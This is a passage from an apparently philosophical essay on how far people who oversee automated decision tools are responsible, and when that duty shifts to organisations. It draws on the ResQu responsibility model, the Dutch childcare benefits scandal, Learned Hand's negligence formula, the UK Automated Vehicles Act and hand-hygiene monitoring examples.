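We can also test how much the false data excuses by imagining that it had been true. If the car really had been stolen, the officers would have been right to stop it, so the error excuses the stop. But car theft does not justify killing the driver, who might not even have been the thief, so the error does not excuse the shooting unless the officers had another reason to fear for someone's life. By the same test, the reviewer's mistaken refusal of money is excusable, since she would have been right to refuse it to someone with forged papers. But the error does not excuse leaving the man without a bed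 if she could have given him the voucher whoever he was.

A more recent case raises the second part of Milo's test. Privacy International's *ANPR database error leads to wrongful arrest* reports that American police stopped Brian Hofer at gunpoint because a number-plate reader had flagged his rental car as stolen. The car had been stolen some months earlier but had since been recovered. Hofer, who chaired Oakland's privacy commission, sued in 2018. The first officer to meet an error like this could hardly have expected it. But once a police force knows that recovered cars can stay on the list of stolen cars, its officers have a reason to confirm a match before they draw their guns.

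### What is left of the argument

Users are not responsible for a disaster if they had no evidence against the system, no time to look for any, and no reasonable alternative to doing what it indicated. Rooksby does not deny this, but she rejects the claim that epistemic enslavement marks the point where responsibility ends.

Van den Hoven has since helped develop a version of the argument that does not mention compelled belief. Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven (2025), in *Harmful epistemic dependence on medical machine learning and its moral implications*, consider clinicians who cannot assess a system's output on the spot. They argue that a clinician who departed from the output would take a moral risk she could not justify at the time, so she has a moral obligation to comply. They call this harmful epistemic dependence.

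Cohen's distinction is no objection to this version of the argument, which concerns what the clinician ought to do rather than what she cannot help believing. This version also partly answers the point about discretion, because being physically free to ignore the recommendation is little use to her if she could not defend doing so. However, if she complied because she was obliged to, she can explain very well why she did it. The revised argument therefore supports the conclusion that she is not to blame, but it gives no reason to say that she is not answerable.

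Van den Hoven wanted someone to remain responsible when disasters happen. He holds that users also have a meta-task responsibility, a duty to make sure beforehand that they can do their work without causing harm.

### When deferring is rational

Much depends on whether deferring was reasonable. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) examines an example from an Israeli cheese factory, where an alarm signals when one of 30 milk containers is empty. The operator then presses a button that flushes the container with detergent. About once a month, a faulty sensor reports that a full container is empty, and pressing the button ruins the milk.

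The alarm is right 99.975 per cent of the time. The operators also have some idea which containers are full, because they connect the pipes when new milk arrives, and they estimate that they are right about nine times in ten. If the alarm sounds and the operator thinks the container is full, the chance that the alarm is false is still only about 0.22 per cent. Flushing a full container costs 5,040 shekels on average, while climbing up to look inside costs 750 shekels in lost production if the alarm was right. The expected cost is therefore about 11 shekels for flushing and 748 for looking, so the operator should flush the container despite the doubt.

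The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let p be the chance that the tool is wrong, given everything the user knows. Let L be the loss from following it when it is wrong, and C the cost of not following it when it is right. On expected cost alone, she should defer unless

p × L > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (L + C).

In the factory, the threshold is 750/5,790, or about 13 per cent. To raise the chance of a false alarm to that level, the operator would need evidence about 600 times as likely to occur with a false alarm as with a true one. A hunch that is right nine times in ten has a ratio of only nine. A clear memory of filling that container half an hour ago might be strong enough, because a full container lasts about four hours.

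Rooksby's air traffic controller looks less reasonable by this standard. If a collision is 100,000 times as bad as holding a plane for a minute, she should hold it whenever the chance of an error exceeds about one in 100,000. When she can see a plane heading for the runway, the chance is surely higher than that. A user can have good reason not to defer to a system that is generally much more reliable than she is, if a mistake would be terrible and caution would do little harm.

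The rule also assumes that p reflects information that the user has and the tool lacks. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, imagine a 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of internal bleeding. An AI system that has performed about as well as human clinicians recommends a full dose of blood thinners. An experienced doctor prefers to monitor the patient without treatment. The patient is stable and, after bad experiences, worries about taking blood thinners again.

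Some philosophers argue that a doctor should defer in such cases, at least as far as the evidence goes. Pozzi and colleagues object, among other things, that doctors must answer to patients by reconstructing the reasons for a treatment. A doctor who defers can say that the system has a good record, but this doesn't explain why the clot is more dangerous than the bleeding in this patient. Citing the system's record may be good enough if the doctor knows nothing that counts against the recommendation. Here the doctor does know something, and a patient who bled after taking the drug could fairly ask why that knowledge made no difference.

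### Measuring the human share

Engineers have tried to put a number on how much a person contributes when she works with an automated system. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. The uncertainty, or entropy, of a variable X is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event that is certain has an entropy of 0. The human share of an outcome Z is the uncertainty about Z that remains once one knows everything the automation measured, inferred and selected, divided by the total uncertainty about Z:

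Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁, …, Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z).

Here Y₁ to Yₘ are the automation's measurements, Yₐ is its analysis and Yₛ is the action it selects. The person's share is 0 if these variables completely determine the outcome and 1 if the outcome is independent of them.

In many systems, the automation gives a single recommendation Y, the person chooses an action X, and the system carries out whatever she chooses. The formula then reduces to

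Resp = H(X | Y) / H(X).

Suppose "pay" and "refuse" are equally likely recommendations at the emergency desk and the reviewer follows 95 per cent of each. She then pays as often as she refuses, so H(X) = 1. Once we know the recommendation, the remaining uncertainty is −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05, or about 0.29. Her share is therefore 0.29. The table gives her share for other rates of following the recommendation.

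| Recommendations followed | Human share |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 75% | 0.81 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 0% | 0 |

The calculation depends on her departing from both recommendations equally often. If she follows all of the "pay" recommendations and 90 per cent of the "refuse" ones, she still follows 95 per cent overall, but her share is about 0.24.

Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the final decision to a human operator. They assume that the operator is rational, knows how good the system is, and has some independent information. When the system is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's share of responsibility falls below 20 per cent. It is 40–60 per cent when both are equally good and 60–80 per cent when both are equally poor.

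An operator who is much worse at the task than the system should still rely on it less if its designers judged the seriousness of errors very differently from the operator. In one example, this difference raises the operator's share of responsibility from under 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent. This matters for policy because a rule that "a human makes the final decision" can be met even when the human's share is close to zero.

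### Why the share is not rational responsibility

The bottom rows of the table look odd for a measure of responsibility. Someone who always does the opposite of what the system recommends has a share of 0, because her actions are perfectly predictable from its output. Someone who ignores the system and tosses a coin has a share of 1, because the model attributes to the human all uncertainty that does not come from the automation, including the coin's. Yet she has considered no reasons and could not justify any of her decisions to the people they affected.

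The reviewer's ordinary work with the flagging tool gives similar results. Here the flag is the tool's output and the reversal of a decision is the outcome. As before, she reads all 60 flagged files and 60 of the other 540, and reverses the wrong decisions she finds. Her share is about 0.44. If she reversed every flagged decision without reading it and left the rest alone, her share would be 0, which seems right. But if she reversed 25 decisions a day at random, without looking at either the flags or the files, she would get the highest score, 1, even though this is the most irresponsible way of doing the job.

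A low share can also mislead. Suppose a tool is always right, and a reviewer reads every file and forms her own view. She agrees with the tool every time, so her share is 0, the same as that of a colleague who agrees without reading. She would have reversed any mistake and her colleague would not have, but the measure does not reflect this difference when the tool makes no mistakes.

Douer and Meyer distinguish causal responsibility from moral responsibility and offer a measure of the causal kind, so none of this refutes them. They also suggest using the measure to gauge meaningful human control, on the premise that such control requires the person to have some causal responsibility for the outcome. But the coin-tosser shows that a high share of causal responsibility is not sufficient for control that responds to reasons, and the careful reviewer who always agrees suggests that it is not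 necessary either.

The share is also an average over many decisions, so it cannot show who is responsible for a particular accident. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) proposes separate measures for that. In the cheese factory, the operator should always follow the alarm, given how good operators' guesses are on average, so Douer and colleagues put the operator's share at zero. But an operator who followed the alarm and flushed a container they had personally filled a few minutes earlier would still have to explain why.

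### How responsible overseers feel

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, studied how overseers' sense of their own responsibility changes when a support tool limits what they can do. They recruited 280 people online and analysed data from 274. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos of a simulated delivery drone. After 30 seconds, the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather or a failing battery. Ten seconds later the video stopped, six possible actions appeared, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

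Depending on the group, a simulated AI system left six, four, two or one of the actions available and greyed out the others as unsafe. In the first nine videos, exactly one action would save the drone, and the system always left it available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale.

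People with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than people in each of the other groups. They also felt they had done less to cause it and knew less about it. These ratings did not differ significantly among the groups with two, four or six actions. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between groups. Faas and colleagues write in their abstract that ratings of the AI system's responsibility did not differ significantly either, but their tests found a difference between the groups with one and six actions.

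The ResQu model would suggest a more gradual increase. If people pick evenly from the actions available and use all six equally often over many flights, their share of responsibility is log₂ k / log₂ 6 for k available actions, or 0, 0.39, 0.77 and 1 for one, two, four and six actions. Felt responsibility seems to have depended more on whether people had a choice than on how many actions were available, though a study of this size could have missed small differences.

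Faas and colleagues conclude that designers may remove bad options as long as overseers keep a meaningful choice, and they warn against pseudo-choices, which only look like real ones. The results for their last video suggest that the warning is needed. No action could have prevented the crash it showed, so the choice between two, four or six actions was itself a pseudo-choice, yet the people who had it felt more responsible. An interface can evidently make people feel responsible for something they could not prevent. If blame requires the ability to prevent the outcome, none of them deserved blame for the crash.

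The order of events may also have affected the ratings. People who had only one action saw it work in all nine earlier videos if they used it. The other groups made more mistakes in those videos, so they may have been more inclined to see the last crash as another of their own mistakes. The participants were presumably all novices, no real drone was at risk, and nobody rated the responsibility of the organisation that deploys the system.

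*Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the same experiment, found that people with only one available action made the most accurate decisions, which was inevitable because that action was always correct. But they felt less autonomous and found the work less meaningful than people with six actions, and the gap grew as the session went on. Among the people with a choice, those who felt more autonomous also chose more accurately, though doing well may have made them feel autonomous rather than the other way round.

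### How responsible other people think they are

Felt responsibility is how responsible a person thinks she is, and ascribed responsibility is how responsible others think she is. Her actual responsibility depends on what she could know and do, and on the reasons she had at the time. The cheese factory example shows that the three can differ widely.

Douer and colleagues described three incidents to five members of staff. In the first, an operator followed a false alarm on a busy morning and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. The shift supervisor had filled the container half an hour earlier but was out of the room. Among the staff, a control-room operator thought the operator in the incident had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. The supervisor held the operator fully responsible, and the finance and quality managers gave similar ratings. In the second incident, the alarm was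 more plausible because the container had been full for some hours, and the loss was smaller. The supervisor and both managers then assigned only partial responsibility.

In the third case, the operator doubts an alarm and checks it. The alarm is correct, and the check delays production by 15 minutes. The quality manager approved, but the supervisor, the finance manager and a production worker held the operator responsible for the loss. An operator in this factory could therefore expect some colleagues to hold them responsible both for following a false alarm and for checking a correct one. Five people's opinions are only anecdotal evidence, as the researchers acknowledge.

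*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) found a milder version of the pattern in a laboratory study. People sorted items into intact and defective ones with the help of an automatic classifier. They felt less responsible when the classifier was better, which fits the model. Those who were poor at the task rated their own responsibility at 4.3 with a weak classifier and 2.5 with a good one. They rated another person's responsibility in the same position at 5.9 and 4.3. Douer and Meyer doubt that people use the two scales in the same way, and after they adjusted for this, the ratings followed much the same pattern.

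These participants also relied on the good classifier less than they should have, because they overestimated their own skill. Their measured share of the decisions was therefore much higher than was optimal under the model. In this case a larger human contribution was a mistake, and a person who insists on her own judgement when a much better tool disagrees may be more to blame than one who defers.

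The managers had some grounds for their judgement of the first incident. They pointed out that the operator could have consulted the supervisor, who would have remembered filling the container. The calculation that favoured flushing compared it only with a 15-minute climb, not with a phone call. If a call costs one minute of production, or 50 shekels, it is not worth making on an ordinary hunch, when the expected loss from flushing is 11 shekels. It would be worth making if the operator thought the chance of a false alarm was above about 1 per cent. To decide whether the operator was to blame, the managers would need to find out what the operator knew about that container when the alarm sounded and whether the supervisor could be reached.

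## Who must make monitoring possible

The benefits reviewer can properly check 120 of the day's 600 decisions, so she is not to blame for the 480 she never opens. But the agency could hire more reviewers, buy a flagging tool or automate fewer decisions. We cannot tell from "ought implies can" whether anyone has a duty to do so, because the principle only rules out duties that people cannot fulfil.

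### Inability as a reason to innovate

In *Engineering and the Problem of Moral Overload*, van den Hoven, Lokhorst and van de Poel (2011) argue that inability can be a reason to change the world. They borrow the term "moral overload" from the economist Timur Kuran. A person's opportunity set contains every option physically and practically open to her. Each of her values sets a minimum that an acceptable option must reach. The options that reach every minimum form her moral opportunity set, and she is overloaded when that set is empty.

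The reviewer's opportunity set contains all the ways she could spend 480 minutes. If one value requires her to check all 600 decisions, and another requires at least 4 minutes per check, no option satisfies both.

Kuran describes several ways of coping with overload, such as making up for a failure later, avoiding the choice, or revising one's values. Van den Hoven, Lokhorst and van de Poel add innovation, which enlarges the set of available options. Suppose you feel obliged to go to your new neighbours' house-warming party, but you also have to look after your baby and cannot find a babysitter. In ancient Greece you would have had to neglect one of these obligations, but a baby monitor now lets you meet both.

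They base a duty to innovate on a principle from the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus: people should arrange things so that whenever they have two obligations, they are able to meet both. A simpler version, which they treat as equivalent, is

O(Op → ◇p).

Here ◇p means that p is feasible, for instance with the money or equipment available. p can be obligatory without being feasible, but under the principle this ought not to happen. If p is feasible only with a certain technology, and T means that people have this technology, it follows that O(Op → T). Van den Hoven, Lokhorst and van de Poel conclude that people who have the obligation should look for the technology.

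This last step does not follow in standard deontic logic, where O(Op → T) yields OOp → OT but not Op → OT. To conclude that people ought to have the technology, one must assume that p *ought to be* obligatory as well as that it is. This extra assumption may be reasonable for looking after babies.

New technology can also create new conflicts. Van den Hoven, Lokhorst and van de Poel give the example of prenatal tests, which confront parents with a choice they did not have before. They also warn against technical solutions to social problems, such as trying to end world hunger by growing more food when the main problem is how food, income and land are distributed.

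The flagging tool reduces the reviewer's overload without ending it. She corrects about 25 errors a day instead of 6, but still makes only 120 proper checks. If the agency announced that every decision now gets a check because the software has looked at all 600, that would be what Kuran calls casuistry, which means using a trick to get round a value without openly giving it up.

### Does a duty include a duty to make it possible?

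Immerman's *Does Ought Imply Ought Ought?* examines the principle that someone who has an obligation also ought to ensure that she fulfils it. If Anita ought to walk the dog this afternoon and is likely to forget, she ought to set an alarm. By the same reasoning, a nurse who knows she forgets to clean her hands ought to arrange a reminder.

Immerman's argument for the principle starts from the view that, strictly speaking, obligations concern only what we control directly, such as our intentions. If two drivers swerve to avoid an animal and one hits it because of a hidden fault in the car, they still seem to have behaved equally well, which suggests that their obligation was only to try. If so, nothing prevents a person from ensuring that she fulfils her obligations. Immerman does not fully defend the premises, and the argument is of little use for the reviewer's caseload, which she does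 not control.

"Ensure" is also too strong. Immerman discusses Professor Procrastinate, who is invited to write a book review and will keep putting it off if he accepts. If he can do nothing now to ensure that he will write it, the principle and "ought implies can" together entail that he has no obligation to do so. The file reviewer notices 90 per cent of the errors in what she reads, so she cannot ensure that she catches any particular one. By the same reasoning, she would have no duty to catch any of them. More plausibly, people ought to take reasonable steps to become able to do their duty. An alarm is a reasonable step even though Anita might sleep through it.

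Philosophers who accept a strong version of "ought implies can" may object that nobody can have a duty to help the reviewer fulfil a duty she does not have. On Vranas's view, she has no all-things-considered duty to check all 600 decisions. But she still has a pro tanto duty to check each one, and the claimants' interests that ground these duties remain after her shift ends. Those interests give someone a reason to increase the number of checks, though the cost can outweigh it.

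The strength of this duty varies from case to case. *What Do We Have to Lose?* describes Jaap, who believes he is obliged to attend a protest in the United States but cannot afford the flight. Perhaps he should save up for the next protest. Hardly anyone would say an aircraft engineer owes him cheaper flights. The agency's duty to its claimants is much stronger, because it makes the decisions that could harm them and chose to automate those decisions.

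### Meta-task responsibility

Van den Hoven's answer to the question of who must act is that a person's task brings with it a duty to make the task possible. He builds on the political philosopher Robert Goodin's account of duties as obligations to "see to it that" something happens. Rooksby sets out three definitions, where X is the task:

- **Task responsibility** is the obligation to see to it that X is brought about.
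- **Negative task responsibility** is the obligation to see to it that no harm is done in bringing about X.
- **Meta-task responsibility** is the obligation to see to it that conditions make it possible to see to it (1) that X is brought about and (2) that no harm is done in the process.

In the logic of "seeing to it", O◇[r]p means that the reviewer ought to be able to see to it that p, but it does not specify who must make her able. Meta-task responsibility, written O[r]◇[r]p, adds that the reviewer herself must see to it that she is able.

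This weakens her excuse for turning away the man with genuine papers at the emergency desk. She could not question the system then, but she could have asked beforehand how often it wrongly reports a forgery and whom to call about it. According to van den Hoven, her dependence on the system is at best a partial excuse. The reasoning resembles tracing in cases of self-imposed inability, except that she failed to improve the bad conditions rather than creating them.

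Rooksby divides the duty into *internal* and *external* meta-task responsibilities. Suppose a man has to feed his dog and plans to take the bus to the butcher's every Saturday. His internal responsibilities concern his own capacities, so he must keep Saturdays free and know which bus to catch. His external ones concern other people and circumstances, such as whether the shop will have chicken livers. Both kinds involve finding out whether the conditions are right and making them right. Rooksby finds external responsibilities rather far-fetched even for a man acting alone, unless they require only reasonable steps.

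External responsibilities are much harder to fulfil in an organisation. The reviewer can keep up with benefits law, which is an internal responsibility. Her external responsibilities would include making sure that the software works and that everyone who supplies data to it does so correctly. Rooksby raises two objections to giving her that duty.

The first, which she calls the Demandingness Problem, is that most employees cannot find faults in complex software, and even experts are unlikely to find most of them before people start using it. The reviewer could ask an expert but could not assess the expert's report. It also wouldn't help much if every reviewer commissioned her own inspection instead of relying on a regular one for the whole agency.

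The other objection is the Source of the Error Problem. Information systems present both data that people entered and results that the software computed, and users often cannot tell them apart. If a claimant's recorded income is wrong, the reviewer may not know whether the program miscalculated it or her manager entered the wrong figure. A junior employee with a full external duty would be responsible for detecting her superiors' mistakes and even their lies.

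Rooksby concludes that we cannot automatically hold individuals to account for failing in these duties, because that would demand the impossible. "Ought implies can" therefore also limits the duty to create ability. Van den Hoven, Lokhorst and van de Poel say that Marcus's second-order "ought" does not imply "can", but this only makes it an ideal to work towards, and we cannot blame the reviewer for falling short of it.

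### Giving the duty to the group

Rooksby proposes that external duties fall first on the group. When people agree to do something together, each takes on a part. If one of them cannot do her part, the others must see that it gets done, but no particular member has to do it until they decide who will. The duty to make sure that everyone can do their part works the same way. It is external to each member but internal to the group, which can appoint a supervisor or hire an independent assessor so that the other members don't need to repeat the work.

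In symbols, O[r]◇[r]p becomes O[g]◇[r]p, where g is the group. Rooksby says the group should distribute the work according to what would have the best results and what would be fair.

She admits that this account fits best when equals decide together, and that it may leave nobody clearly accountable for a disaster. The reviewer is not her managers' equal and did not help set her caseload. This is a reason to give most of the duty to the people who set it, since they can also change it.

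Individual employees keep a smaller duty to stop sometimes and consider how the system behaves, and to report anything odd. They can do this because they are not under time pressure all day. Rooksby recommends that employers give them training, extra time for any supervision they have to do, and ways to raise problems, such as an internal ombudsman or an anonymous complaints office.

Sometimes there is no group to take on the duty. *Just a Cog in the Machine?* applies the philosopher Collins's idea of a duty to collectivise to researchers in nanotechnology. Two of her conditions for this duty are that something is morally pressing, and that either nobody has a duty to do it or too many of those who have one fail to act. If several agencies bought the same flagging tool and none could detect its rarer faults on its own, their managers might have a duty to set up a shared register of errors.

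### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Sattlegger, van den Hoven and Bharosa (2022), in *Designing for Responsibility*, apply these ideas to a real system somewhat like the reviewer's. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to give each childcare benefit application a risk score. Civil servants, who saw the scores but not the reasons for them, examined the applications with the highest scores, and the system approved the rest automatically. Until October 2018, not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score.

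The authority could make a family repay up to five years of benefits because of a missing signature. It automatically labelled anyone who had to repay more than €3,000 as having acted with intent or gross negligence, and then refused them a payment plan. Between 25,000 and 35,000 people received this label from 2012 to 2019, and 94 per cent of the labels were wrong. The government eventually resigned. Much of the harm to families came from the repayment rules, which would have been harsh however files were selected.

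Sattlegger and colleagues explain meta-task responsibility using the example of an official who has to make correct payments on Friday. Before then, she *and relevant others* must make sure she can do so, and they must not do anything that would prevent her. Including other people answers much of Rooksby's objection. In the Dutch case, the main duty fell on the developers and higher management, who should have given the civil servants enough information and freedom to judge the applications. Politicians also shaped these conditions. Ministers wanted the benefits office to run like a machine, and the tax authority was under pressure to fund its enforcement from repayments and fines.

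Some civil servants told their managers that the procedure was harming people. The department's legal advice was that the authority was only carrying out the law, and the concerns went unresolved. The civil servants had done what Rooksby asks of individual employees, but reporting a problem is of little use if nobody has to act on the report.

Sattlegger and colleagues conclude that individual moral responsibility cannot be satisfactorily distributed after the event, because nobody had designed the system so that individuals could take it. This may be too pessimistic. They relied on official reports and outside inquiries, and they acknowledge that this made it hard to distinguish the responsibilities of different units or individuals. A fuller record might identify managers who read the warnings and had the power to act on them, and so met the usual conditions for blame.

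### When it is negligent not to use a tool

Courts have long had to decide when people should have used an available device. In March 1928, the tugs *T. J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges from Virginia towards New York when they ran into a gale off New Jersey, and each lost a barge. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, and several other tugs had taken shelter. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had no working radios, and few owners of such tugs supplied radios at the time.

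In 1932 the American judge Learned Hand nevertheless held the tugs liable. Radios were cheap and fairly reliable, and he reasoned that an industry's normal practice does not settle what is reasonable, because the whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device. Strictly speaking, he found the tugs unseaworthy, but the case has become a standard authority on negligence.

The captains could not have heard the forecast without a radio, so the fault was the lack of one. The owners had a duty to supply radios and could have bought them before the voyage.

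Hand gave a general formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while the attendant who was supposed to watch it was away. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Hand thought it fair to expect the attendant to be aboard during working hours, since the wartime harbour was crowded. But he added that the barge need not be the man's prison. The formula can therefore limit a duty to monitor as well as create one.

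To apply the moral version of this test to the benefits agency, suppose 30 of its 600 daily decisions are wrong, each uncorrected error costs a claimant €300 on average, and reviewers recognise every error in the files they open. A precaution is then worth taking if it costs less than the losses it prevents.

| Precaution | Extra errors corrected per day | Worth taking if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|
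| Flagging tool for the one reviewer | 18.67 | €5,600 a day |
| Second reviewer, without the tool | 6 | €1,800 a day |
| Second reviewer, once the first has the tool | 1.33 | €400 a day |

If a reviewer costs the agency €500 a day, the agency ought to hire a second one as long as no tool is available. Once a tool is available, the agency ought to buy it, and after that it no longer has to hire the second reviewer.

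Someone who thinks every claimant is owed a proper check will not accept this result. The formula adds up losses regardless of who bears them, and here the agency saves money while claimants bear the remaining errors. The average of €300 also obscures much larger losses, such as a family losing its home. The calculation is stronger evidence that an agency does too little than that it does enough.

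It also requires knowing how well the tool works. Tug owners in 1928 could easily find out whether a radio received the forecast. If an agency knows nothing about a tool's errors on the agency's own cases, it has a duty to test the tool before any duty to use it.

### Applying the formula to human oversight

Laws such as the EU AI Act require people to oversee certain AI systems. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin argues that these laws require an overseer to be present without ensuring she has the capacity to do the job. He wants courts to use Hand's formula to set a better standard.

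Htin's main example is a hospital that uses AI to find tumours from patterns in scans that no doctor can see. If the hospital asks a doctor to verify the output by looking at the scan, the burden "approaches infinity" because she cannot do it. The formula then implies that she was not negligent, which is consistent with "ought implies can". Htin concludes that the formula is useless here unless lawyers redefine the burden. But the burden is infinite only for that one precaution. The hospital could order a biopsy, measure how often the system is wrong, or decide not to use it, and the formula applies to each of these.

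Htin proposes three sets of duties. The organisation that deploys a system should design the work around what people can do. For example, it might ask a judge to write down her reasoning before she sees a risk score. It should also train people for failures as well as normal operation. Htin cites the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, in which the pilots did not notice for several minutes that the automatic throttle had malfunctioned. The developer should have to show that people can oversee its product. Developer and deployer should both monitor the system in use, and deployers should report serious failures to a central database. Once a fault had appeared there often enough, other companies could no longer call it unforeseeable.

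Htin supports the developer's duty by citing the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's principle that liability should rest with whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. A developer needs to act only once to make a system easier to understand, whereas thousands of users would each have to work around its opacity. This is a good answer to who must make monitoring possible, but the answer depends on the obstacle, since no developer can shorten the reviewer's list of cases.

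His proposal for proving negligence is less convincing. If an AI system causes harm that nobody can explain, Htin would presume the developer negligent unless it had followed a recognised risk-management standard. This would help victims, who rarely have access to the evidence. But courts would have to remain free to find that a standard followed by the whole industry is too low, as in the *T. J. Hooper* case.

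Htin also describes the employee in the 2018 Uber crash as a "liability sponge", someone who absorbs blame for a badly designed system. Chiodo and colleagues wrote that Uber bore no liability, but Htin notes that the company reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. Prosecutors still charged the employee, who had the least power to change how the test was run.

### Releasing the person who cannot monitor

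The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with the problem by ending the driver's duty to watch. Under the Act, a car counts as travelling autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or the road in order to intervene immediately. The person in the driving seat is then the "user-in-charge" and does not commit the driving offence if the car speeds or drives dangerously while an authorised self-driving feature is on.

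The immunity lasts only until the car has asked her to take over and given her enough time to do so. She is then responsible for the driving again, so she has to stay fit to drive. The immunity also does not cover duties unrelated to how the car is driven, such as having insurance.

An "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, takes over responsibility for the car driving safely and legally. Regulators can fine it or suspend its authorisation, and hiding safety information from them can be a crime. If nobody in the vehicle is in charge, a licensed operator has to oversee the journey. Under an earlier Act of 2018, an insurer compensates people injured by the car and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

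The Act became law in May 2024, but much of it depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the government said it would allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026 and bring the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, drivers cannot rely on the immunity until then.

The rule avoids holding someone responsible for monitoring she could not be expected to do. But it applies only when the car can drive itself well enough without her monitoring it. The Uber employee would not have been a user-in-charge, because the job was to watch the road and intervene. Drivers who supervise less capable systems also keep the full duty, although research on vigilance suggests they will struggle to fulfil it. The Act gives them some protection by making it an offence to market such systems in a way that could make people think they don't need to watch the road.

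### Too few responsible people or too many?

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that when AI causes harm, the real problem is that many people are responsible for it. This contrasts with the worry that dividing duties among reviewers, managers, developers and insurers might leave nobody responsible for the result.

Kiener's argument depends on what he calls strict moral answerability. A person is answerable for a harm, even if she was not at fault, when she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type. Kiener uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through sheer bad luck. It would be callous of the driver to say that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes the family an account of what happened, even if it is only that he took every care and could not stop in time.

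Kiener supports this with John Gardner's idea that a reason we fail to satisfy still gives us reason to do the next best thing. For the driver, that includes answering to the family. Kiener presents this as the best explanation of such cases, not as a proof.

He then imagines a self-driving car that crashes in fog. Carol designed its software, which sometimes mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road and speeds up. Dan, the owner, fitted economical tyres with less grip. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are both answerable for the whole crash, because sharing responsibility with more people does not reduce each person's responsibility. Testers, regulators and designers who contributed are answerable too.

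It is not feasible to hold all these people answerable, but singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

The argument is harder to apply to overseers, who mostly contribute to harm by failing to prevent it. Kiener sets aside the difficulties about omissions. If failing to stop an error counts as contributing to it, the reviewer is answerable even for errors in files she had no time to open. On the view defended here, she owes the claimants in those files only an explanation of how she chose which files to read. The practical difference is small, since "I could check only 120, and this is how I chose them" may be a complete answer in either case.

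Kiener and Sattlegger et al. may both be right about the Dutch scandal. Many people can owe the families an answer even if hardly any of them meets the conditions for blame. But having many people to ask may not help a family much. The civil servant can truthfully say that she saw only a score, the developer that he built what the department ordered, and the minister that she never saw the file.

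Kiener suggests that someone can resolve the dilemma by *taking* responsibility, which gives others permission to hold that person answerable without injustice. A company that applies to become an authorised self-driving entity similarly agrees in advance to answer for how the car drives, and it has the power to change the software. Singling out the company is therefore not arbitrary, and others who contributed to a crash can still be asked to answer for their part. The benefits agency could likewise name an official who answers to claimants for decisions nobody checked. That official should be able to change the caseload, which rules out the reviewer.

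## Tools that monitor and regulate a person's own conduct

The nurse's badge checks her own conduct, unlike the benefits reviewer's tool, which the reviewer uses to check a system's work. A tool like the badge can change what the nurse notices, what she stands to gain or lose, and what she can do, and these changes affect her responsibility differently.

### Four tools for one nurse

Suppose the nurse knows that she forgets, and buys a wristband that buzzes when she reaches a bedside without having cleaned her hands. When she feels the buzz and turns back to the dispenser, she does so because she accepts the norm, so her conduct is norm-guided. She deserves credit for arranging the reminder, though perhaps less for each cleaning than a colleague who manages to remember on the same busy shift. (Ilari, similarly, deserved less praise for staying calm once he had his smartwatch.)

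If the hospital issues the wristband without asking her opinion, she may still treat the buzz as a useful reminder, in which case her conduct is as norm-guided as before. Or she may respond only because the ward manager can hear it. Whether she is to blame for ignoring a warning depends partly on how reliable the warnings are. If the wristband also buzzes whenever she steps up to a bed to ask a question and touches nothing, she will learn to disregard it, and one missed cleaning will be weak evidence of how much she cares.

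A nurse whose score affects her pay has a different kind of reason to clean her hands. Fortune (2023) cites a *New York Times* finding that eight of ten major private employers in the United States tracked productivity, in ways that could make staff lose a bonus or a promotion. A nurse who cleans her hands only for the bonus resembles Kant's shopkeeper, who treats his customers fairly because it is good for business. Her patients are safer, but she earns no moral praise. Most people would have both kinds of reason, and the best test of which one matters is probably what they do when the scoring stops. The score also creates a new way to do wrong, since a badge that counts dispenser uses will count a squirt of disinfectant that a nurse wipes on her uniform.

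The last tool is the ward door that opens only for staff who have just cleaned their hands. A nurse who passes through it can still be following a norm. If she cleans her hands because she worries about infection, without thinking about the door, she acts for the same reason as she did before the hospital installed it, even though the door would have stopped her if she had been careless. But the door also stops staff from breaking the rule when they would be justified in doing so. If a patient is choking and the dispenser is empty, the nurse cannot get in, and the hospital is responsible for the delay.

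| Tool | Is her conduct norm-guided? | Praise | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder she chose | Yes, if she responds because she accepts the norm | For arranging it and for responding | For ignoring it without good reason |
| Warning her employer imposed | Yes, on the same condition | For responding | The same, but less if many warnings are false |
| Score that affects her pay | Only so far as she also acts for the patients' sake | To the same extent | For neglect, and for cheating the count |
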